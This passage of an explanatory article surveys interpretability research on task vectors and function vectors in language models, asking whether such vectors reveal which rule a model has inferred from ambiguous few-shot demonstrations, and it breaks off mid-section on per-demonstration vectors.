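# Task vectors and function vectors as evidence of which rule a language model has inferred

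## What does it mean to ask which rule a model has inferred?

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It can often perform a task without a description of it if the input text, called the prompt, contains a few worked examples. For instance, it will usually continue "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →" with "Nairobi". Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Each input-output example in the prompt is a demonstration, and the last input, which the model must answer, is the query. A rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, which many papers call a task.

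Demonstrations do not always pin down one rule. Take this prompt:

put → put, let → let, cut → cut

Suppose the examples in a prompt fit both copying and the English past tense. If the query is "hit", both rules give "hit", so the answer doesn't show which rule the model has inferred. If the query is "buy", copying gives "buy" and the past tense gives "bought". A query on which the candidate rules give different answers is a disagreement query.

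Saying that the model has inferred copying rather than the past tense at least predicts that it would answer new queries such as "buy" and "sing" by repeating them. But a model could also copy rare verbs and inflect common ones, in which case neither rule describes it. A stronger claim is that something inside the model already determines its answers to new queries while it processes the demonstrations. Since 2023, researchers have extracted vectors, called task vectors or function vectors, from models' internal states. These vectors encode the demonstrated task and make a model perform it in other contexts. If they also encode the choice between copying and the past tense, researchers could identify that choice before the model receives a query.

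### Fully ambiguous, partly ambiguous and conflicting prompts

A prompt with demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) is fully ambiguous between rules A and B if A(xᵢ) = B(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, and A(x) ≠ B(x) for at least one other input x. If the second condition failed, A and B would be the same rule under two names.

Ambiguity is always relative to a list of candidate rules, and the list is never complete. The prompt above also fits the past participle. "Buy" cannot distinguish that rule from the past tense, since both give "bought". That would take a verb whose two forms differ, such as "sing" (sang, sung).

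Two other kinds of prompt resemble the fully ambiguous one and are easier to study.

| Prompt | Example | Copying fits | Past tense fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully ambiguous | put → put, let → let, cut → cut | all demonstrations | all demonstrations |
| Partly ambiguous | put → put, let → let, buy → bought | two of three | all demonstrations |
| Conflicting | buy → bought, go → go, sing → sang, walk → walk | two of four | two of four |

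A partly ambiguous prompt mixes ambiguous demonstrations with clear ones, which fit only one candidate rule. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two ambiguous demonstrations for each clear one, a ratio they chose to keep the task identifiable but not trivial. In their past-tense task, "let: let" is ambiguous because it also fits copying, while "make: made" is clear. In their French translation task, "menu: menu" is ambiguous for the same reason, and "soldier: soldat" is clear. The clear demonstrations give such a prompt a right answer, so a vector that encodes the past tense may reflect only those demonstrations.

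In a conflicting prompt, no single candidate rule fits all the demonstrations. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *EVERYTHING EVERYWHERE ALL AT ONCE*, gave models 20 demonstrations of each of several tasks in random order, for instance country names followed sometimes by the capital, sometimes by the continent and sometimes by the country's name in uppercase. If two rules appear in the activations here, it is because the prompt contained examples of both, which is different from a model keeping open two explanations of the same data.

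Much of the evidence on task representations comes from partly ambiguous and conflicting prompts. It applies to fully ambiguous prompts only by analogy. In a fully ambiguous prompt, both rules fit the demonstrated outputs equally well, so anything that favours one rule over the other must come from the model's training or from the choice of inputs.

### What answers alone can show

The older way to find out which rule a model follows uses only its outputs. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built fully ambiguous prompts for text classification. In their leading example, every text labelled 1 is a positive film review and every text labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or subject. They then tested the model on inputs that separate the two features, such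 as a positive restaurant review, which the model labels 1 if it goes by sentiment and 0 if it goes by subject.

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, in random order and with the bare labels "0" and "1". The team drew three sets of demonstrations per experiment and tested each on 1,200 disagreement queries. The models were davinci and text-davinci-002, two long-superseded versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the second of which was further trained to follow instructions. The default feature was the one that the dataset's own labels record, and the team compared it with one alternative at a time, such as length, punctuation or capital letters. The table gives the share of disagreement queries on which the model followed the default feature, averaged over the alternatives.

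| Default feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Whether one sentence entails another | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes or no answer to a question | 38.2% | 73.4% |

So a model can strongly favor one rule even when the demonstrations fit more than one, and two models from the same family can favor different rules on the same prompts.

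The figures near 50% are harder to interpret. When sentiment competed with the source of the review (film or restaurant site), davinci followed sentiment on 56.1% of the queries. It may have followed sentiment on some reviews and source on others, or the two answers may have been nearly tied on all of them. It may also have used a third feature. With only two labels, every answer counts as following either sentiment or source, even if the model used neither. This ambiguity is the reason to examine the model's internal state.

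Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) report a close newer analogue in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits, each with a one-bit label. One candidate rule copies the first bit, and the other takes the majority value of three bits at fixed positions. When every demonstration fitted both rules, GPT-4's answers to queries on which the rules disagree matched the first-bit rule, the simpler of the two, in tests of 50 prompts. In a control that included demonstrations contradicting the first-bit rule, its answers agreed more with the majority rule. However, a label that contradicts copying the first bit fits flipping it, and flipping also predicts the majority answer on the query. The control therefore shows that GPT-4 can abandon the first-bit rule, but leaves open whether it ever computed a majority.

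### Weights on rules

A simple formula makes the notion of an undecided model precise:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | rule, prompt) × P(rule | prompt)

The sum has one term for each candidate rule. Each term multiplies the probability of an output if the model were following that rule alone by the weight of the rule given the prompt. Xiong and colleagues wrote this formula for language models and called it an over-simplification. Deora and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind nearly all language models) on sequences in which each symbol depends either on the last symbol or on the last few. The formula is exact in that setting, because the best possible prediction is a weighted sum of this form.

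Suppose, for illustration, that only two rules are possible, copying the input and giving its past tense, and that before any demonstrations they have weights of 60 and 40. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the demonstrated outputs under that rule. Both rules predict "put → put", "let → let" and "cut → cut" with certainty, so the odds stay at 60 to 40 however many such verbs the model sees. On the query "buy", the model should then give "buy" a probability of 60% and "bought" 40%.

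A further demonstration, "buy → bought", rules out copying, which gives it a probability of zero. If we instead allow for slips in 1% of demonstrations, the weights become 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 for copying and 40 × 0.99 = 39.6 for the other rule, so copying keeps a probability of about 1.5%.

The most probable output doesn't show how a model divides its weight between rules. In the example, that output is "buy" whether the model favors copying 60–40 or puts all its weight on it. Si and colleagues likewise recorded only the top answer in their GPT-3 experiments, so 97.3% is the share of queries on which that answer followed sentiment, not an estimate of the weight that text-davinci-002 gave to sentiment.

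Real models can respond far less to clear demonstrations than the formula predicts. In one condition of the same study, half of the 16 demonstrations were clear evidence for the alternative feature. They raised the share of disagreement queries on which text-davinci-002 followed that feature from 7.6% to 99.3% when the feature was the source of the review, but only from 0.9% to 2.0% when it was the final punctuation mark. With a 1% slip rate, eight clear demonstrations should multiply the odds for punctuation by 99⁸, or roughly 10¹⁶. An implausibly small prior weight on punctuation would be needed to offset this. More likely, the model did not register the feature well, or its updating did not follow Bayes' rule at all.

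The claim that ambiguous demonstrations leave the odds alone rests on two assumptions, and both can fail.

One assumption is that a prompt writer would pick the same inputs under either rule. Suppose instead that someone demonstrating copying picks from 10,000 words of every kind, while someone demonstrating the past tense picks from 1,000 verbs. Any particular verb is then ten times as likely under the past tense, so three verbs in a row shift the odds by a factor of a thousand, before the outputs are considered. Odds of 60 to 40 in favor of copying become 60 to 40,000. Psychologists call this the size principle, and *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models follow it. When people are told that a program has produced 16, 32 and 2, and are asked whether it will also produce 12, they tend to settle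 on the narrow rule (powers of two) over the broad one (even numbers). Five models, including GPT-4o, showed no strong effect of this kind when asked directly, though an effect appeared once the prompt spelled out the properties of the numbers.

Inputs can also favour a rule by resembling the inputs that went with it in training. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) studies a linear-regression model in which the ratio of two rules' weights has one term for how well each rule fits the outputs and a separate term for this resemblance. When the rules fitted the outputs about equally well, the weight still went to the rule whose training inputs were more similar. In the running example, a list of verbs could favour the past tense simply because such lists usually accompany grammar exercises.

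The other assumption is that each candidate is a single fixed rule. If one candidate is a flexible family of rules, it must spread its probability over all the outputs its members could produce, which leaves less for the outputs that did occur. Demonstrations that fit both it and a fixed rule therefore count against it. Deora and colleagues show that, for their sequences, this penalty grows with the number of free parameters in the family and with the logarithm of the sequence length. Transformers they trained on both a simple and a complex family followed the simpler one when both could explain the data. Transformers trained only on the complex family did not, so the preference depended on which families were in the training data.

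### Inside the model

Looking for these weights in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, requires some knowledge of the model's structure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of that structure that most of this research uses.

The **residual stream** is a running vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, that the model keeps at each token position. It starts as a code for the token, and every later step of the computation reads from it and adds to it.

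A **layer** is one such round of reading and adding. A model runs through its layers in a fixed order (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer consists of an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part that works on each token separately. After the last layer, an output layer turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

**Attention head.** The attention part of a layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the current token's residual stream. Heads can therefore bring what the model has computed at "put → put" to the arrow after "buy".

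Three tools for inspecting or changing the residual stream recur in the experiments.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the model's activations. One could train it on prompts that clearly demonstrate a rule, half of them copying and half past tense, and then apply it to the ambiguous prompt "put → put, let → let, cut → cut". A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it.

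The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the residual stream of a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring words. After "buy →", it might show the score of "bought" rising relative to "buy" in the middle layers. It would help little after "hit →", since both rules favour "hit". It can also miss a rule that is present. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors that steer a model even though the logit lens does not detect them.

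**Injection** means adding a vector from one run to the activations of another, or overwriting them with it, to see what the model then does. Wang and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations, h ← h + αv, where h is the residual stream, v is the vector and α is its strength. They vary both α and the layer. In the running example, the experimenter would take v from the run that ends in "hit →" and inject it into a run on the bare prompt "buy →". The output "bought" would indicate that v carries the past tense. The experimenter should also check the probability of each rule's answer, because a vector that mixes the two rules would still produce a single top answer.

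### Three meanings of "before"

A claim that a vector shows the rule before the outputs diverge can mean three different things.

Asking which rule a model has inferred can mean asking before the model receives a disagreement query, one on which the candidate rules give different answers. The experimenter extracts the vector from a prompt that ends in "hit →" and uses it to predict what the model will do with "buy" in a separate run. This sense is the most useful and the most demanding, because the model's choice of rule may depend on the query. If a model copies some verbs and inflects others, there is no choice to detect until it receives the query.

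When the prompt ends in "buy →", a researcher can read the model's activations at an earlier token, inside the demonstrations. Most language models process text from left to right, so activations there cannot depend on the disagreement query, "buy". The activations at the arrow in "cut →" are the same as if the prompt had ended there, with two demonstrations and "cut" as the query. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors, like task vectors, tend to work only when they come from the token just before an answer, which is a colon in its prompts.

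Reading the rule "before the answer" can also mean reading it at an earlier layer. The experimenter takes the vector from the final arrow, after "buy", at a middle layer, before the output layer has produced an answer. This is the weakest sense because the disagreement query is already in the prompt, so the vector may encode the developing answer "bought" rather than the past-tense rule. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can inject the vector into a run on "sing →". A rule should produce "sang", while a stored answer should produce "bought" again.

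## How are task vectors and function vectors extracted, and what do they carry?

Two groups independently found that a language model's activations contain a vector that can stand in for the demonstrations in a prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used the residual stream at the prompt's last token and called it a task vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) added up the outputs of a few attention heads and called the sum a function vector. Most later work uses one of these two methods or a close variant. It has confirmed the basic effect, but has also found that the vectors work on fewer models than the first results suggested and carry information beyond the task.

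### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues started from a hypothesis about in-context learning. Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T([S, x]) for the model's answer. In principle the answer could depend on S and x in any way. For instance, the model might find the demonstration most similar to the query and adapt its output. The hypothesis is that the computation splits into two parts:

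T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

The first part compresses the demonstrations into a vector θ(S) without using the query. The second part, f, applies that vector to the query without using the demonstrations again. If this is right, θ(S) contains everything about the demonstrations that affects the answer, including the inferred rule.

An ordinary run doesn't keep the two parts separate, because attention gives the last token access to both the query and the demonstrations at every layer. The extraction procedure closes both routes:

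1. Run the model on the demonstrations, followed by a dummy query (an arbitrary input unrelated to the real one) and an arrow.
2. Save the residual stream at that last arrow after layer L. This is θ(S).
3. Run the model on the real query and an arrow, with no demonstrations.
4. At layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with θ(S), and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

In the running example, the vector comes from the run that ends in "hit →" and never contains "buy", so it cannot simply store the answer "bought". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly.

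The team chose the layer L by trying each layer on a separate set of examples and keeping the best, which was a middle layer in every model. They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven open models from Meta's LLaMA family and EleutherAI's GPT-J and Pythia, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the injected vector preserved 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models got only 10–20% of answers right.

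The averages conceal large differences between tasks, as these results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model show.

| Task | Query alone | Query with injected vector | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |
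| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

If θ(S) represents the task, it should change little when the demonstrations change but the task stays the same. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from the smallest LLaMA model, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. In a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar vectors close together, each task formed its own cluster. Measuring distances directly also showed that vectors of one task lay closer to each other than to those of other tasks. However, the tasks also differ in the words in their demonstrations, so the clusters could partly reflect vocabulary. Vocabulary can't distinguish the two rules in a fully ambiguous prompt, because it is the same under both.

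In an ordinary prompt, later layers could still use the demonstrations directly instead of θ(S). To test this, the team kept the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and overwrote the last token's activation with the vector of another. With past-tense demonstrations and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With next-letter demonstrations and a vector for uppercase, it gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With last-item demonstrations and a vector for the first item, it gave the first item 78% of the time. This third result is weaker evidence because the LLaMA models already gave the first item for 77–96% of queries without any help, so erasing the "last item" task might have been enough to produce it.

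These results suggest that after the middle layers the model relies mainly on what the last token has already gathered.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues first observed a similar effect when they averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to GPT-J's activations at layer 12 while it processed a single word. The model gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. To find a more effective vector, they examined the attention heads, because only attention heads can move information from the demonstrations to the last token.

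They first ran the model on a set of prompts Pₜ for each task t, keeping only prompts that it answered correctly, and averaged the output aₖ of each head k at the last token:

āₖ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ aₖ(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

Next they corrupted the prompts by shuffling the outputs among the demonstrations. A past-tense prompt might become "buy → sang, sing → went, go → bought, take →". No rule now connects inputs and outputs, and the model is less likely to answer "took". It can still do so sometimes, because the outputs are all past-tense verbs.

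They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt p̃ while replacing the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts. The resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer y is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE(k | p̃) = P(y | p̃, with aₖ replaced by āₖ(t)) − P(y | p̃)

If the replacement raised the probability of "took" from 10% to 14%, for example, the effect would be 0.04. Averaging over all tasks and corrupted prompts gives each head one score. The function vector of a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads:

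vₜ = Σ āₖ(t), summed over the top heads k

The team used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. They used the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ from task to task. The team added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Unlike overwriting, adding keeps the information already there.

The method needs adjusting for ambiguous prompts. After "put → put, let → let, cut → cut, hit →", the correct answer is "hit" under both rules, and shuffling the outputs breaks both. A head could therefore score highly by carrying either rule, so researchers have to select heads on clear tasks before reading them on ambiguous prompts. They also need to compute vectors for single prompts, because vₜ is an average over many.

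The table gives accuracy averaged over six tasks, including antonyms, French translation and the past tense. It includes only queries that the model answered correctly from ten intact demonstrations.

| Model | Shuffled prompt | Shuffled prompt + vector | Query alone | Query alone + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
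| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The function vector clearly improves on the averaged residual stream, which raised GPT-J's accuracy on queries without examples to only 9.5%. Results are higher on shuffled prompts than on queries without examples, partly because shuffled prompts still show what kind of word to output.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence of the form "The word 'x', means", the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%. The share rose from 2.4% to 52.7% even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". With the vector for English-to-French translation, GPT-J sometimes wrote the rest of the sentence in French. Demonstrations of single-word translation also fit the broader task of writing French, and the vector evidently carried some of that task.

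### What is in the vector?

A function vector might merely favour certain output words. To see which words, Todd and colleagues applied the model's output layer directly to the vectors. The past-tense vector gave "received", "changed" and "killed", and the capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "negate", and the French vector gave meaningless fragments.

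The team then constructed artificial vectors that favour the same 100 top words as the originals. If only the vocabulary mattered, these should work equally well. On bare queries, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms and from 70.5% to 5.7% for capitalising a word, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capital cities. Output vocabulary therefore accounts for much of the capital-city vector's effect but very little of the antonym vector's.

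*Steerable but Not Decodable* later examined 12 tasks in six models and found that even vectors with over 90% accuracy translate into incoherent lists of words. A small nonlinear probe found the right answer in five of the ten cases in which a vector worked but the logit lens missed it. Every prompt in this study named the task, unlike those of Todd and colleagues, so the vectors may partly have strengthened a task that the prompt already specified. Still, if the vector from an ambiguous prompt does not translate into past-tense verbs, that is little evidence against the model having inferred the past-tense rule.

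Function vectors can sometimes be combined by addition and subtraction. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first. They then computed:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The composed vector made the model name the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from demonstrations of that task and 32% for ordinary prompting with ten demonstrations. But when the task was to translate the last item into French, the composed vector succeeded in 6% of cases and ordinary prompting in 45%. So selecting an item and transforming it seem to be separate parts of the vector in some tasks, but not all.

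The vectors also contain information about the prompt's format. Todd and colleagues found that they still worked, though less reliably, across 20 templates with different labels and separators. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested larger format changes, comparing open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice questions. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, vectors from the same type of format were very similar even across concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (0 means orthogonal and 1 means the same direction).

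In their example with the word "salty", the antonym vector's effect on outputs depended on the prompts it came from. A vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads whose outputs group by concept across formats, but at most 4 of the top 20 were also function-vector heads. Comparisons between the vector from an ambiguous prompt and reference vectors for copying and the past tense should therefore use the same format throughout, because differences in format could outweigh differences in the rule.

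### How widely do the methods work?

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families. The table shows how often an injected vector recovered a given share of the accuracy the same model reached with five demonstrations.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |
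| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |

Even these figures are optimistic, since they come from the best layer for each model and task and, for the tuned version, the best strength and number of heads. Some models needed far more heads than Todd and colleagues had used. For capitals in one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all heads in the model. In such a model, more than a few heads carry the task.

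*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies when task vectors form by training small transformers from scratch. Three-layer models were trained to infer a linear function from examples. With an injected task vector and no demonstrations, their mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The vectors were often weak and mixed with information about the query, and in deeper models the task information seemed to spread over several layers. The vectors also depended on the prompt's layout. Yang and colleagues found none when an arrow separated input from output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. A model can therefore learn a task from demonstrations without storing it in one place.

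### Which heads does the model need?

Before 2023, the leading explanation of in-context learning involved a different type of attention head, the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how these heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head predicts B after the next A. The paper argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, even in large models. In the running example, an induction head at the final arrow would attend to the words that followed earlier arrows and favour repeating "put", "let" or "cut". None of these is the correct answer for "buy" under either rule.

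Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both roles and took the top 2% for each. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The roles are still related, because function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

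Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations much more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models. When they left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

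The disagreement with the earlier paper arises largely because that paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more in all but the smallest models.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. Heads with high function-vector scores and little induction still contribute a lot to accuracy, which is hard to explain if function-vector heads instead combine induction with something else.

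These experiments disable heads while the model processes the original demonstrations, so they can show that ordinary in-context learning depends on function-vector heads. Injecting a vector into another prompt cannot show this.

However, heads that respond to the task can push towards different answers. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B, and selected heads sensitive to the labels. Some supported the correct answer and others, which the paper calls cancellers, opposed it. Disabling the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one model the two groups almost exactly offset each other, so disabling both left the average preference for the correct answer unchanged.

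One of the paper's example prompts suggests an explanation for some of this opposition. Its demonstrations are:

3,5 → A; 1,2 → B; 4,5 → A; 2,3 → B

The intended rule assigns A if the sum exceeds 7, so the correct answer to the query "6,3" is A. Another rule in the same experiment assigns A if the second number exceeds 3. It also fits all four demonstrations, but it gives B. A head that opposes the "correct" answer on an ambiguous prompt like this may be supporting the other rule. If so, summing all the heads' outputs would hide the disagreement that researchers use ambiguous prompts to find. The heads' roles also depend on the task. One group opposed correct answers on a number task but supported them on antonyms.

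### The same task from an instruction

A user can also specify a task in words, such as "Map a country to its capital city". If models had one representation of each task, instructions and demonstrations should produce the same vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 datasets in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They adapted Todd and colleagues' method to instructions by replacing the shuffled demonstrations with uninformative text, such as passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks.

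The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top heads for instructions were mostly different from those for demonstrations. Of the top 20 in each group, 7 were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is more than expected by chance (fewer than one in the larger model), so the mechanisms partly overlap.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. This suggests that they carry different information, though the evidence is weakened by the fact that in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much. The heads are also not interchangeable, since a vector built from demonstration activations in the instruction heads mostly worked better than one built from instruction activations in the demonstration heads. The team concluded that learning from demonstrations may be the more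 basic ability, which fits their finding that instruction vectors work best in models further trained to follow instructions.

Davidson and colleagues point out that their method may have missed a common representation. The instruction heads also had lower scores, so the task may be spread over many heads outside the top 20. Still, a model may well have no single representation of "past tense". In that case, a vector obtained by asking for the past tense would be a poor reference for what the model inferred from "put → put, let → let, cut → cut".

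### A vector that causes a task need not be the rule the model used

Successful injection shows that a vector is sufficient to make a model perform a task in another context, but not that the model used the same rule on the original prompt. For example, Todd and colleagues combined vectors from prompts for three other tasks into one that made the model name the capital of the last country in a list, which none of those prompts had demonstrated. The model performed this task better with the vector than from demonstrations.

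An injected vector can also act through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which steering worked through "dormant pathways", separate from where the information appeared to be encoded.

The opposite error is possible too, since a model can follow a rule that its task vector fails to transmit. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the original ones. In the simplified transformers they analyse, a model with one blended demonstration (x̄, ȳ) predicts

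ŷ = c · ȳ (x̄ · x)

where c is a constant and x̄ · x is a single number that measures how similar the query is to the blended input. Every answer is then a multiple of the same vector ȳ. Now take a rule that swaps pairs, turning "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Both answers must be multiples of ȳ, so the vectors for "a" and "A" must lie on one line. Swapping them twice must restore the original, which is possible only if they are equal or exact opposites.

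Real models show the predicted pattern. With ten demonstrations of case swapping, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters answered every query correctly, but injecting its task vector gave only 55% accuracy. Separate vectors for each direction reached 91% and 99%. A single vector worked in both directions for copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), which roughly correspond to the two exceptions in the proof. Anyone relying on injection alone would have concluded that the model had not inferred case swapping.

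Accuracy is also a coarse measure of whether a vector captures the model's state, because a vector could reproduce the top answer and still turn a 60–40 split between "buy" and "bought" into near-certainty. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes comparing the full output distribution after injection with the one the original demonstrations produce.

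Stronger evidence requires intervening on the model as it processes the original prompt. If a vector encodes the rule the model is using, removing it there should change the answers to disagreement queries, where the candidate rules give different answers, in the way that rule predicts. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments come close, but disabling whole attention heads removes whatever task they carry, so it can't show whether that task was copying or forming the past tense. The choice of test queries also matters, because a vector can pass the usual checks and still encode another rule, for instance if the test contains no disagreement queries.

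## How does a prompt's function vector form when some examples fit two rules?

In the prompt "put → put, let → let, buy → bought, sing →", only the third demonstration distinguishes forming the past tense from copying. If the model answers "sang", that demonstration has outweighed the other two by the final arrow. In two papers, a research group at Saarland University has studied how this happens. One maps how information passes between parts of a prompt, and the other measures how much each demonstration contributes to the function vector.

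### Contextualise, then aggregate

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, on five tasks: copying, forming the past tense, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. To test whether the model needs a connection between two positions in the prompt, they replaced the information that flows along it with information from a prompt of random words. If accuracy stays about the same, the model doesn't need that connection.

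They started with a reduced model that processes each demonstration separately. It keeps the connections from each input to its own output, from each output to the last token before the answer, and from the query to that last token. With ten demonstrations, the reduced model came close to the full model's accuracy on the past tense (93% against 99%) and copying (96% against 100%), but fell far short on capital cities (41% against 88%) and capitalisation (55% against 99%). To recover at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on the last two tasks, the team had to restore connections between different demonstrations.

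The model therefore seems to work in two stages, which the paper calls contextualisation and aggregation. In the lower layers, each demonstration's representation takes in information from earlier demonstrations. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads, mostly function-vector heads, collect the results at the last token.

The past tense hardly needs contextualisation when every demonstration is clear, but this changes when many of them also fit copying:

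| Clear demonstrations | Ambiguous demonstrations | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62% | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 66% | 34% |
| 3 | 0 | 96% | 84% |
| 3 | 7 | 95% | 56% |
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 93% |

Adding seven ambiguous demonstrations to three clear ones had almost no effect on the full model's accuracy but lowered the reduced model's by 28 percentage points. Most of the reduced model's wrong answers were copies of the query. So contextualisation seems to stop ambiguous demonstrations from outweighing the clear ones. It can't make up for a lack of clear ones, since the full model did about as badly with one clear and two ambiguous demonstrations as with one clear demonstration alone.

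Contextualisation could help in at least two ways. The representation of an ambiguous demonstration, such as "put → put", might absorb information from a clear neighbour that the task is the past tense. Or the representation of a clear demonstration, such as "buy → bought", might absorb information that its neighbours are ambiguous and change to override them. Bakalova and colleagues tested both ideas on prompts with seven ambiguous demonstrations out of ten, using a version of the model with enough connections to reach 90% accuracy.

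Bakalova and colleagues first replaced what the last token receives from the ambiguous demonstrations with activations from prompts that contain no clear ones. Accuracy stayed at 90%, so the model can do the task without information from "buy → bought" reaching "put → put". When they instead replaced what the last token receives from the clear demonstrations with activations from entirely clear prompts, accuracy fell to 46%. These replacements still demonstrated the past tense, but the model had processed them without any ambiguous examples nearby. The researchers conclude that the clear demonstrations are the ones whose representations change when the two kinds are mixed.

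Attention heads might give a clear demonstration more weight, or they might copy different information from it. The experiment altered both at once, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### One vector per prompt, and one per demonstration

To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues needed a function vector for each prompt, rather than an average over many prompts like Todd and colleagues'. An average shows what the prompts have in common but hides what each demonstration contributed. It would also be misleading for ambiguous prompts. If half of them led the model to copy and half led it to use the past tense, the average would lie between the two rules even though no single prompt had produced a mixture.

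A prompt's vector, v(p), is the sum of the function-vector heads' outputs at the prompt's last token. The team used six models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and selected 20 to 70 heads in each.

To isolate the contribution of demonstration i, they masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that demonstration and to the query. The same heads then give a vector vᵢ. The question is whether these separate vectors add up to the vector of the whole prompt:

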